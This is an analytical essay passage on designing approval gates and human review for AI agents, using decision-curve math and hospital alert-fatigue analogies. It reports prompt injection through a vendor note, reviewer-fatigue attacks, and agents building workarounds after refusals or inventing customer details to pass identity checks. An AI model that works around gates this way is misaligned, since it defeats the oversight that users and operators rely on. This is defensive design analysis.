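People do better in other experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The plainest gave a short description of the action. The fullest also restated the user's instructions and summarized what the action would do when combined with earlier steps.

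| | Plain prompt | Fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped | 45% | 76% |
| Harmless actions approved | 92% | 86% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 27 | 43 |
| Review zone | 0.41% to 1.5% | 0.45% to 2.6% |

The last row uses L = 1,000 and b = 10, with a review cost of 1 for the plain prompt and 2 for the fullest, since reviews with the fullest prompt took about twice as long. The fullest prompt raises the upper limit of the zone because people miss fewer unsafe actions. It also slightly raises the lower limit, because each decision takes longer and people reject more harmless actions. The fullest prompt is the better choice only above a risk of about 0.5%. These limits are rough because there were only 20 people per prompt.

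A sensitivity of 45% with a plain prompt is more than three times what Anthropic's testers achieved. One likely reason is that half the actions were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a reason to keep reading. Yan's experiment fits this explanation, since 7 of its 18 actions were unrequested and people who had to approve each action blocked 60%. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session that might include dozens of ordinary prompts. The three studies used different people, tasks and definitions of harm, so the frequency of harmful actions can't be the whole explanation. But a team that tests its reviewers on many harmful actions should expect them to do worse on real traffic.

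Some approval prompts leave out information that even an alert reviewer would need. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly from software issue trackers. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't show that code. In 80 reports, including some with uninformative prompts, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. People chose to publish these complaints, so the reports illustrate ways that review fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

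### What one prompt does to the next

Net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight. That is reasonable for biopsies, since a needless biopsy on one man doesn't make the next man's biopsy less accurate. But it poorly describes a person answering prompts, because each prompt uses up some of the attention that later ones need.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, or by 0.24 percentage points per prompt. Another 50 prompts are still to come, each with a 1% risk of a loss of 1,000. One needless prompt now adds

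0.0024 × 50 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.2

to the expected loss. That is more than the direct cost of the review, which is 1. The full price of the prompt is therefore 2.2, and at that price the reviewer would need a sensitivity above 25% for the zone to exist. If the later prompts carry a risk of only 0.1%, the added loss is 0.12 and hardly matters. A needless prompt does the most damage when dangerous ones follow it.

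The effect can also mean that a classifier that detects more harm prevents less of it. At the error rates given earlier, Anthropic's fast filter alone produces about 51 false alarms in 600 classifier calls, and the full pipeline produces two or three. Suppose a person reviews every flag, and by then reviewers catch 5% of the harmful actions flagged by the filter but still catch 17% of those flagged by the pipeline. Per million actions, they would stop 47 of the 934 harmful actions the filter flags and 141 of the 830 the pipeline flags. This assumes that false alarms from a classifier tire people as much as the routine prompts in Anthropic's study did.

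Turan simulated the problem with his 125 labeled actions, of which 83 were dangerous. His simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

He tried every cut-off on the risk score and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the gate allowed them or the tired reviewer approved them.

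| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two-thirds, even though the simulation did not penalize use of the reviewer's time. With a reviewer who never tired, the same risk scores and Turan's cost weights had favored escalating almost everything. Turan says the result follows from the fatigue curve, which he assumed and did not measure. A different curve could change the best share to escalate or make full escalation the safest policy again.

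Anthropic's testers provide a partial check on the curve. With C = 10, the simulated reviewer's reliability falls from 100% to 20% after 50 reviews. The testers' sensitivity declined similarly, to a little under a third of its early level, but it started at only 17%. A fresh human reviewer may therefore be a much weaker safeguard than the simulation assumes.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer down. A cautious gate that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A gate that escalated only 26% of routine actions blocked the attack completely until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, both gates were equally vulnerable, so the less cautious gate made the attack more work but did not prevent it.

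The simulation scores every reviewer against one set of labels, but reviewers may disagree about those labels. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict rule-follower. Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On a similar measure for pairs, the cautious reviewer agreed more with the strict one (0.71) than with the pragmatic one (0.42). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority view matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. The reviewers were simulated, and their roles made some disagreement almost certain. Still, some of the missed dangers a study records may be differences of opinion, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a reviewer's sensitivity.

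Hospitals have a similar problem, called alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, but many of the warnings are irrelevant to the patient, and doctors get used to dismissing them. A doctor usually knows the patient and has already decided on the drug, so they weigh the warning against a considered judgment. A person supervising an agent may know nothing about a command before the prompt appears, so they depend more on the prompt and have less other information to judge by once they stop reading it.

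Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off, which reduces the reviewer's sensitivity to zero in those sessions. The expected harm of a needless prompt should include the chance that it leads someone to turn off permission checks, but there is no published estimate of that chance.

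### Setting a review budget

One way to limit fatigue is to fix the number of reviews per day. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) adapted net benefit to limited resources. Their "realized net benefit" counts only the benefit that a hospital can deliver. In one example, a model recommends patients for intensive care, but only three beds are available. Patients who need a bed and can't get one no longer count as a gain, so the model's realized net benefit is lower than the net benefit shown on its decision curve.

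The hospital can recover part of the loss by converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients. A converted bed costs more, so a false alarm that fills one carries a larger penalty. A team could similarly keep an expert on call. For branch deletions, the threshold for an ordinary $2 review is 0.5%. If the expert costs $10 and reviews equally well, the threshold for calling the expert is 2.5%. Once the day's ordinary reviews run out, the gate should call the expert only for deletions above that risk.

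A shortage of reviewer attention is harder to notice than a shortage of hospital beds, because a reviewer who has run out of attention can still click "approve", and the log will show a completed review. A gate therefore needs an explicit limit on the number of prompts, since nothing else in the process will stop them.

Any such limit implies a harm ratio. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day and the gate sends the riskiest ones to a person. Ten actions have a risk above 1%, ten have a risk between 0.5% and 1%, and 180 have a risk between 0.1% and 0.5%.

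| Reviews per day | Risk of the last action reviewed | Implied harm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 199 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 999 |

With 20 reviews a day, the team acts as if one catch were worth 199 false alarms. It may have chosen 20 because that was all one person could manage, without considering harm.

The team can compare this figure with the harm ratio it gets by asking people. If they say a catch is worth 999 false alarms, the budget is too small, because the next review would prevent five times as much harm as it causes. That is a good argument for a second reviewer. If they say 50, the threshold is about 2%, and the reviewer should stop there even with some of the day's 20 reviews left, because the remaining actions don't justify the attention.

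A fixed review budget also changes the threshold whenever traffic changes. If the agent starts proposing 2,000 actions a day with the same mix of risks, 20 of them will have risks above 1%. Those 20 use up the budget, so the threshold becomes 1% and the implied harm ratio falls from 199 to 99. The team should revisit the budget when it adds agents or gives them more work. Otherwise, the gate will become more permissive without anyone deciding that it should.

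These ratios hold only if the reviewer catches every harmful action. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, stopping one takes about 1,470 reviews at a risk of 0.5%. At $2 per review, preventing the loss of a branch worth $500 then costs $2,940. A team that budgets from the number of escalated actions and ignores the catch rate would calculate $400.

Fatigue can help set the budget. In the example with L = 1,000 and b = 10, review stops being worthwhile when sensitivity falls below 13.1%, which happens after about 16 prompts on the straight line from 17% to 5%. After that, the gate should allow or refuse actions by itself until the reviewer has rested, or pass the remaining cases to someone else. If each needless refusal counts as a loss of 200, the required sensitivity is only 3.6%, and a tired reviewer is still better than none for actions in a narrow range of risk. The figure of 16 comes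 from a line through two averages from one study, so a team shouldn't adopt it without measuring its own reviewers.

The team can measure its reviewers' sensitivity as Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing a prompt with a harmful command that can't run. If reviewers stop 18 of 40 planted commands, their sensitivity is probably between 31% and 60%, well above the minimum in the example. If the team spreads the planted commands at random over early and late prompts, it can also see how quickly performance declines. It should record how often reviewers reject harmless actions too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted command. Each planted prompt uses part of the day's budget, and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully while it lasts.

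## From single actions to whole sessions

An agent's later actions in a session build on its earlier ones, but we count actions one at a time in a review budget and treat them like separate patients in a decision curve.

### Small risks over many actions

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, each with an independent 0.1% risk of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

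The threshold for branch deletions stays at 0.5% however long the session is, so a deletion with a 0.1% risk still doesn't need review, even though the accumulated risk makes it look too dangerous to allow. One review costs $2 and averts an expected loss of 40 cents (0.1% of $400). Reviewing all 500 actions multiplies both figures, costing $1,000 to avert $200. The accumulated risk matters more for deciding whether to start the session. The expected loss without review is $250, so the work should be worth more than that.

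This argument requires the losses to add up and each review to affect only the action under review, but the risks don't have to be independent.

The second condition fails when the actions share a cause of error. If the agent has misread "clean up old branches", all 40 deletions it has planned may be unwanted. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1%. Each deletion still has a 0.1% risk, but one review covers all 40 and could prevent a loss of 40 × $400, or $16,000. The threshold for asking about the first deletion is then 2/16,000, or 0.0125%. The gate should trigger one review and, if the user approves, allow the other 39 deletions without another.

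Blocked actions tend to cluster. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks in environments that restricted network access, files and privileges. Five tasks accounted for half of all blocked operations. Runs that hit the network restrictions averaged 10.5 network denials, mostly because the agent kept trying.

The threshold is higher when a loss can happen only once. Suppose each of the 500 actions has a 0.1% risk of wiping a $2,500 database that nobody needs until the session ends, and a $2 review always prevents it. If the database could be lost repeatedly, at $2,500 each time, the threshold would be 0.08% ($2/$2,500) and the gate should review every action. But it can be lost only once, and a database saved early is still exposed to later actions. With 250 actions to go, protecting it until the end will take $500 more in reviews, so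 saving it now is worth only $2,000 and the threshold is 0.1% ($2/$2,000). The cheapest policy is therefore to allow the first 250 actions and review the last 250.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Some harm comes only from a combination of steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The threshold for sending a file can stay the same, but the risk estimate has to account for the earlier steps.

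Their November 2026 study of 80 volunteers tested whether people notice such cases. Besides the plainest and fullest prompts, it included two in between.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% |

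Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organizing that information is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either prompt.

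The researchers also built a monitor that records which files the agent used to make each new file. They tested it as an automatic gate on two small models, with 120 attacked runs and 120 harmless ones for each. For the agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, the gate cut attacked runs with an unsafe effect from 52 to 6, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. In a separate test, the monitor caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% without its memory of those steps.

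Half of the runs were attacks, a far higher share than in normal use. If attackers targeted one session in 1,000, the same rates would mean about 87 spoiled harmless sessions for each harmful one prevented. That ratio could be acceptable for a company's financial records but too high for routine email.

Permitted steps can add up to a violation even without an attacker. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. An agent built on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard and in 20 of 60 with a guard that checked each action against the task's purpose. A guard that tracked total disclosure prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the value of tracking the total depends on the agent.

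### When to hand over a task

An agent partway through a task also has to decide whether to continue or hand over to something more capable. Once the cost of finishing the task is included, Shaikh's August 2026 rule is that a small model should hand over to a larger one when its own chance of success falls below

q − g/L + (T − t) × k/L

- q is the larger model's chance of success.
- g is the cost of handing over.
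- L is the cost of a wrong final answer.
- T is the number of steps in the task, and t is the current step.
- k is the cost of each step the small model takes.

The formula compares two expected costs. Handing over costs g + (1 − q) × L. Letting the small model finish the task costs (T − t) × k + (1 − b) × L, where b is its chance of success. The threshold is the value of b at which the two costs are equal.

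In Shaikh's numerical example, q is 0.9, g is 0.15, L is 1, k is 0.002 and T is 40. The threshold is 0.9 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002, or 82.8%, at the first step and 75% at the last. It falls because handing over saves only the cost of the remaining steps, and fewer remain as the task goes on. The small model should therefore continue with up to a 17% chance of failure at the first step and up to 25% at the last.

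The threshold under this simple rule always falls, but the rule compares handing over now only with never handing over, and leaves out the option of waiting for more information. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model succeeds on 60% of tasks, so the rule hands over most of them after the first step. The rule's average cost per task, counting compute and errors, is 0.195, compared with 0.151 for the best policy. The best policy's threshold stays between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it jumps to 75%. With different cost settings, the best threshold can fall, or fall and then rise.

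The formula counts only a wrong final answer as harm, so, like any forecast of task success, it is suited to deciding whether an agent should continue, not to approving a particular action. It also requires the length of the task, which is often unknown. If a person takes over, g may grow as the task goes on because they have more to read, which would make the threshold fall faster.

### What agents do after a refusal

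Anthropic tells the agent in auto mode not to work around a refusal, and says a false alarm results in "a single retry", but some false alarms are much more disruptive.

Davidovich and colleagues tested agents that received only ordinary error messages, with no explanation of the policy. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable under the restrictions, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up early (2.4% of runs without restrictions and 2.7% with them). More often they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. On two tasks the researchers examined closely, the median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling tools from source code.

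Sometimes a blocked agent has no other way to complete the task. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes three public incidents in which a product blocked something the user had clearly authorized and offered no way forward. In one, Codex rejected deletions of specific cache folders with only the words "blocked by policy". *NOMOS* (2026) describes an airline agent whose first booking attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the retry because the user's confirmation had covered only one attempt, and the case went to a human agent.

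Catching a harmful action may also just delay the harm. If Anthropic's full pipeline catches 83% of harmful actions and the agent tries three routes to the same harmful result, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, assuming independent errors. Auto mode's limit of three refusals in a row stops the agent from trying a fourth route.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated airline and retail service. A checking model could reject up to three proposals per turn, after which the system accepted the agent's next proposal so the task could continue. In one setting, the checker intercepted 94% of rule-breaking proposals. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, often because they invented customer details to get past identity checks.

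If the checker rejects three actions and the agent then commits a violation, the checker is credited with three catches even though the harm still happens. This was rare, happening in only 28 episodes. Rule-abiding success was close to zero with or without the checker, so the checker didn't cause the low success rate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated it.

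These reactions can change which gate is best. Suppose a false alarm on a branch deletion usually costs a five-cent retry, but one in 50 ruins $20 of work, so the average cost is 45 cents. If a refusal always averts the $500 loss, the harm ratio is about 1,110. If the agent finds another harmful route half the time, the ratio falls to about 555. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, Anthropic's fast filter alone is better than the full pipeline above a ratio of 778, so the team should use the filter alone in the first case and the full pipeline in the second.

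A team can influence what an agent does after a denial. *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, has one setting that makes the agent ask the user for permission and another that makes it suggest a workaround. Asking is safer when the likely workarounds are as dangerous as the original action.

### Repeated alarms in hospitals

Hospital warning systems recalculate a patient's risk many times during a stay, so researchers can count alarms by patient or individually. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both counts for a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a model that predicts emergencies in a children's intensive care unit, and compares that model with the staff's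 twice-daily risk assessments.

| Share of alarms that were correct | Counted by patient or admission | Counted one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model | 14.5% | 4% |
| Children's intensive care model | 12% | 4% |
| Staff assessments in the same unit | 11% | 10% |

A hospital that would accept ten false alarms for each correct one has a threshold of 9%. The sepsis model meets this threshold when results are counted by patient, but not when each alarm is counted separately. In the children's unit, the model and the staff look equally precise per admission, but the staff are clearly more precise per alarm. The model still detected far more of the emergencies, 73% compared with 23% for the staff.

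Each false alarm should be counted separately because staff have to respond to every one, but several correct alarms about the same emergency should count as one benefit because they save the patient only once.

Silencing repeat alarms reduces interruptions but can hide an important alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alarm, the sepsis model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later alarms closer to the onset of sepsis. A "don't ask again" option at a gate could cause the same problem if choosing it for a harmless command also silences the prompt for a later, harmful one.

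Length of stay also distorts per-patient counts. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, point out that longer stays produce higher peak scores by chance. Similarly, if errors are independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless calls raises at least one false alarm in about 18% of harmless sessions with 50 calls and 87% of those with 500. Teams should therefore compare gates on sessions of similar length.

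### Action, plan or session

The single action is the right unit for approval when losses are additive and errors have separate causes. An action should be defined by its effect, however many commands it takes. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and 40 deletions made with one pattern are likewise one decision.

Reviewing a whole plan is better than reviewing each action when one misunderstanding could spoil many steps, or when the steps are harmful only together. Suppose reviewing a list of 40 deletions takes ten minutes and costs $10, while reviewing them separately costs $80. If each deletion has a 0.1% chance of being unwanted, and either kind of review prevents $400 of harm per unwanted deletion, each prevents $16 of harm on average, so only the plan review is worthwhile. People also reject plans far more often than single commands. Approval of a plan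 should cover only the steps the reviewer saw, and the gate should check any step that departs from the plan as a new action.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically worked from start to finish and left users to inspect the result. Approval at the end of a session comes too late for anything irreversible. The gate should instead keep running totals of what the agent has deleted, spent and disclosed during the session, and use them to estimate the risk of the next action.

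The session is also the best unit for measuring the gate, if the team counts each distinct loss once and counts every interruption. If an agent tries to delete the same branch three times and the gate stops only the first two attempts, the team should record one miss and no catches.

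## When a miss cannot be undone

Counting each loss once per session does not determine how much weight each loss should get. People may say that any number of prompts is acceptable to prevent some losses, such as customer records being posted on a public website. The harm ratio is then infinite, so the threshold, 1/(1 + harm ratio), is zero.

At a threshold of zero, false alarms carry no weight, so a policy's net benefit is the base rate multiplied by its sensitivity. Asking about everything has a sensitivity of 100%, so no policy can have a higher net benefit. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, asking about everything beats even a classifier that misses one harmful action in a million and stops 0.4% of harmless ones, once the harm ratio exceeds about one billion. Because the result at a threshold of zero is the same for every classifier, it can't help a team choose one or decide whether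 a better one is worth building.

The threshold is also very sensitive to the estimated loss. If losing the customer database costs $10 million instead of $100,000, the threshold for deleting it falls from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 4 million, and few teams will ever have enough records to distinguish those two risks.

Asking about everything is the best policy only if reviewers also stop every harmful action they see. Suppose a reviewer catches 89% of harmful actions and approves 97% of harmless ones, and that a review counts as a loss of 1 and a needless refusal as a loss of 10. Under the review-zone formulas, the gate should allow an action with a 0.1% risk if the possible loss from harm is below about 1,460, send it to the reviewer if that loss is between 1,460 and about 79,000, and refuse it if the loss is higher. As the loss from harm grows without limit, the best policy is therefore to refuse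 everything, which is the same as having no agent.

Refusing everything carries risks too, since an agent that isn't allowed to change the customer database can't fix a security hole in it. Sunstein (2003) makes this objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm. He calls the principle "literally paralyzing" because doing nothing can also cause serious harm.

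### What irreversibility adds to a large loss

The harm ratio already lowers the threshold when a loss is large. A team that lowers it again because the loss is permanent may be counting the same harm twice. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because nobody gets the time back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it doesn't call for special precautions. He says irreversibility is often just one aspect of how serious a harm is.

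Economists use "irreversible" more narrowly, for a decision that gives up the chance to choose later with better information. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper Claude Henry published the same year. As Sunstein describes it, Arrow and Fisher imagined an authority deciding whether to open a redwood forest to logging before it knows what the forest is worth. If the authority preserves the forest now, it can still allow logging later, but logging now would rule out preservation.

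The OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through a similar choice. Preserving a forest for good is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing to preservation is worth 190 on average. Waiting, and clearing the forest only if it turns out not to be valuable, is worth 230. The extra 40 comes entirely from learning which case is true, so waiting gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

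This value is the average result of choosing after the truth is known, minus the best average result of choosing without knowing it. Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that it is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion.

At a gate, the equivalent of preserving the forest is to hold an action for a while before running it. Suppose that holding it costs d, and that with probability q the truth comes out in the meantime, perhaps because the user reads a message or a colleague objects. If the action turns out to be harmful, the gate cancels it. If no news arrives, the gate runs it, which assumes that the action is valuable enough to be worth the risk. For an action that is harmful with probability p and would cause a permanent loss L, the expected costs are:

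run now = p × L

hold first = d + p × (1 − q) × L

Holding is better when

p > d / (q × L)

Now suppose that someone can repair the harm at a cost of u once they discover it, and that they are as likely to discover it after the action runs as they would have been during the delay. Running the action now costs

p × [q × u + (1 − q) × L]

and holding costs the same as before. The undiscovered losses, p × (1 − q) × L, appear on both sides and cancel, so holding is better when

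p > d / (q × u)

With d = 1, q = 0.8, L = 1,000 and u = 20, the gate should hold an action with permanent effects if its risk exceeds 0.125%, but hold a repairable one only if its risk exceeds 6.25%. The second threshold is 50 times the first, which is the ratio of L to u.

The chance of learning something, q, matters as much as the size of the loss. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the threshold for permanent harm rises from 0.125% to 1%. If q is zero, the gate should run or refuse the action at once, however large the loss, because waiting has a downside and no benefit.

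*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates two related quantities that economists call "option value". The first is the value of what you will learn, given that you have chosen to preserve. The second is the net value of preserving when you expect to learn. For an action with permanent effects and a 0.5% risk, the information gained by holding it at the gate is worth 0.005 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 4. Subtracting the loss from the delay leaves a net value of 3. A team should use the net value to decide whether to hold an action.

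Waiting can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but delay permanently loses the chance to prevent some warming. Suppose an agent at a gate finds a company's access key on a public page and proposes to cancel it. Canceling the key by mistake would interrupt a service until someone issued a new one, a loss of 20. Leaving the key active for an hour would give strangers time to use it, an expected loss of 100. The formula gives 100/(0.8 × 20), which is more than 1, so the agent should cancel the key at once no matter how likely it is to be wrong.

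Option value can also be small compared with errors in valuing what is at stake. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. A team with a poor estimate of L should probably improve it before refining its estimate of q.

### Watchful waiting

Doctors often delay a treatment they can't undo. In watchful waiting, they observe a patient at intervals and treat only if the disease gets worse. Driffield and Smith (2007), in *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting*, valued watchful waiting as traders value a financial option, a right to buy later at a fixed price. Their example is an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling in the body's main artery. At each check, the patient's condition can improve, stay the same or get worse. They worked backward from the last possible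 decision to find the best choice at each check. Under the resulting rule, doctors operate immediately if the expected net benefit of treatment is high, discharge the patient if it is very low, and continue observation if it is in between.

The same backward reasoning can show how long to hold an action. Suppose a permanent deletion has a 0.5% risk of causing a loss of 1,000, and each hour of delay causes a loss of 1. There is an 80% chance of learning the truth in the first hour but only a 10% chance in the second, because anyone who was going to reply has probably done so by then. Waiting the first hour would avert an expected loss of 4, which is more than the loss from delay, but waiting the second would avert only 0.5. The gate should therefore hold the deletion for one hour and then run it.

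Delaney (2021), in *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window*, considers when to list a patient for a heart transplant if the patient was born with only one ventricle (a chamber that pumps blood out of the heart) and has been kept alive by childhood surgery. Delaney's model gives two thresholds for the probability that a transplant would succeed. A patient above the upper threshold is still too well for such a dangerous operation, and a patient below the lower one is too ill to survive it. The rule is to list patients between the two, and to list them earlier if they are declining fast or the wait for an organ is long. Delaney tested the rule only on hypothetical cases.

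*Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside* describes a similar risk in cancer care, where treatment may no longer be possible after a delay.

Delay often does less harm at a gate than in a hospital, because a branch waiting for deletion doesn't usually get worse. But doctors learn from each examination, while holding a command provides no new information unless someone arranges a source for it. Putting an action in a queue that nobody reads only delays it. The gate should also reassess the action before running it, because a colleague may have started using the branch in the meantime.

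### Capping the miss rate

A team that can't quantify the harm of a miss may prefer to set a limit, such as missing no more than 5% of harmful actions, and then minimize false alarms within it. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, says this approach is common in disease screening because some consequences of errors, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify.

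A cap still implies a price. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, show that the best classifier under a cap is also the best classifier for a certain set of costs. For a gate with base rate π, their result gives

implied harm ratio = λ × (1 − π) / π

Here λ is how many percentage points the false positive rate must rise to lower the miss rate by one point. In March, moving from Anthropic's full pipeline to its fast filter alone raised the false positive rate by 8.1 points and lowered the miss rate by 10.4, so λ was 0.78. At a base rate of one in 1,000, that gives a harm ratio of 778, the same switching point as on the decision curve.

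| Cap on the miss rate | Policy that meets it with fewest false alarms | Implied harm ratio, 1 in 1,000 harmful | Implied harm ratio, 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full pipeline | 4.8 to 778 | 48 to 7,790 |
| 10% | Fast filter alone | 778 to 13,850 | 7,790 to 138,600 |
| 5% | Ask about everything | above 13,850 | above 138,600 |

Someone who chooses a 10% cap on misses because it sounds reasonable is therefore valuing one catch at 778 false alarms or more. If the agent improves until only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same cap implies at least 7,790 false alarms per catch, even though losing a branch is no worse than before. The cap also treats all misses alike, so a gate could catch every bad refund, miss the one deleted database, and still meet the cap.

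Huang shows that a classifier tuned to catch exactly 95% of cases in the researchers' own data catches fewer than 95% of new cases on average, because the tuning partly fits chance patterns. If a learned classifier approaches the best possible one as data accumulate, it is not guaranteed to meet the cap on misses when data are limited. Huang offers two corrections, one meant to catch 95% of cases on average and the other meant to catch at least 95% with high probability.

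By the 3/n rule for perfect test scores, a gate has to catch all of about 60 randomly chosen harmful actions to show that it meets a 5% cap on misses, and all of about 300 for a 1% cap.

A gate can always meet a single cap on the classifier's misses by escalating everything. If the cap also counts human errors, it may be impossible to meet, because a reviewer who misses 11% of harmful actions can't meet a 5% cap by reviewing more of them. Tian and Feng note that several caps together may also be impossible to meet. For example, a team may find no available classifier that keeps both misses and false alarms to at most 1%, and the caps don't show which one to relax.

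### Prohibitions and "hard deny" rules

Claude Code's auto mode has rules that Anthropic calls "hard denies". Under the main one, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Organizations can add their own rules, which apply even when one of their users asks for the action. A user who still wants to send the code or secrets has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

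A prohibition has practical advantages over a very low threshold. Nobody has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 40,000 from 1 in 4 million, and a tired reviewer can't approve the action. A prohibition is also harder to get around by persuasion, because a convincing explanation can lower a risk score but shouldn't change a rule that allows no exceptions.

A ban also stops harmless actions. Suppose one outside upload in 10,000 is a leak, and refusing a harmless upload costs $5 because the user has to send the file by hand. A ban is better than allowing all uploads only if a leak costs more than about $50,000. If a leak costs $5,000, the ban costs ten times as much as it saves. The ban therefore makes sense only if the actual loss is large enough, even though the person who writes the rule may see the harm ratio as infinite.

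Deciding what the rule covers also involves weighing the harm of leaks against the harm of blocked work. Anthropic's classifier checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, and somebody has to decide which destinations to trust. A broader definition of "outside" prevents more leaks but blocks more ordinary work, as a lower threshold would.

A rule against approving data leaks works only when the classifier detects the leak. Anthropic's full pipeline missed 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks in its March test. Working around a rule can also create risk, because a user who leaves auto mode to make one upload loses the classifier's protection for everything else until they switch back.

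Prohibitions can also conflict. "Never delete customer data" and "never keep customer data longer than 30 days" are both sensible rules, but an agent can't obey both on day 31. This is a small example of Sunstein's paralysis, and the team can resolve it only by deciding which violation is worse.

### Separate thresholds by severity

A team can sort actions into classes and set a threshold for each class, instead of banning the worst actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes based on whether the people responsible for an agent can reverse what it did.

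| Class | After the action | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Run |
| R1 | They can restore the earlier state exactly | Run, then notify |
| R2 | A further step makes up for it at a known cost | Ask, or draw on an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall it or make up for it | Never run without explicit permission |

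They labeled 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 of them (21.5%) in R4. Any message to an outsider belongs there, because deleting it later doesn't make the reader forget it. A one-line thank-you note to a customer is therefore in the same class as destroying the only copy of a database. If the class alone sets the policy, the threshold for the note is zero, which is absurd. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility should not replace severity. The classes are better used to choose the loss in the formula, which is the repair cost for R1 and R2 and the full loss for R4.

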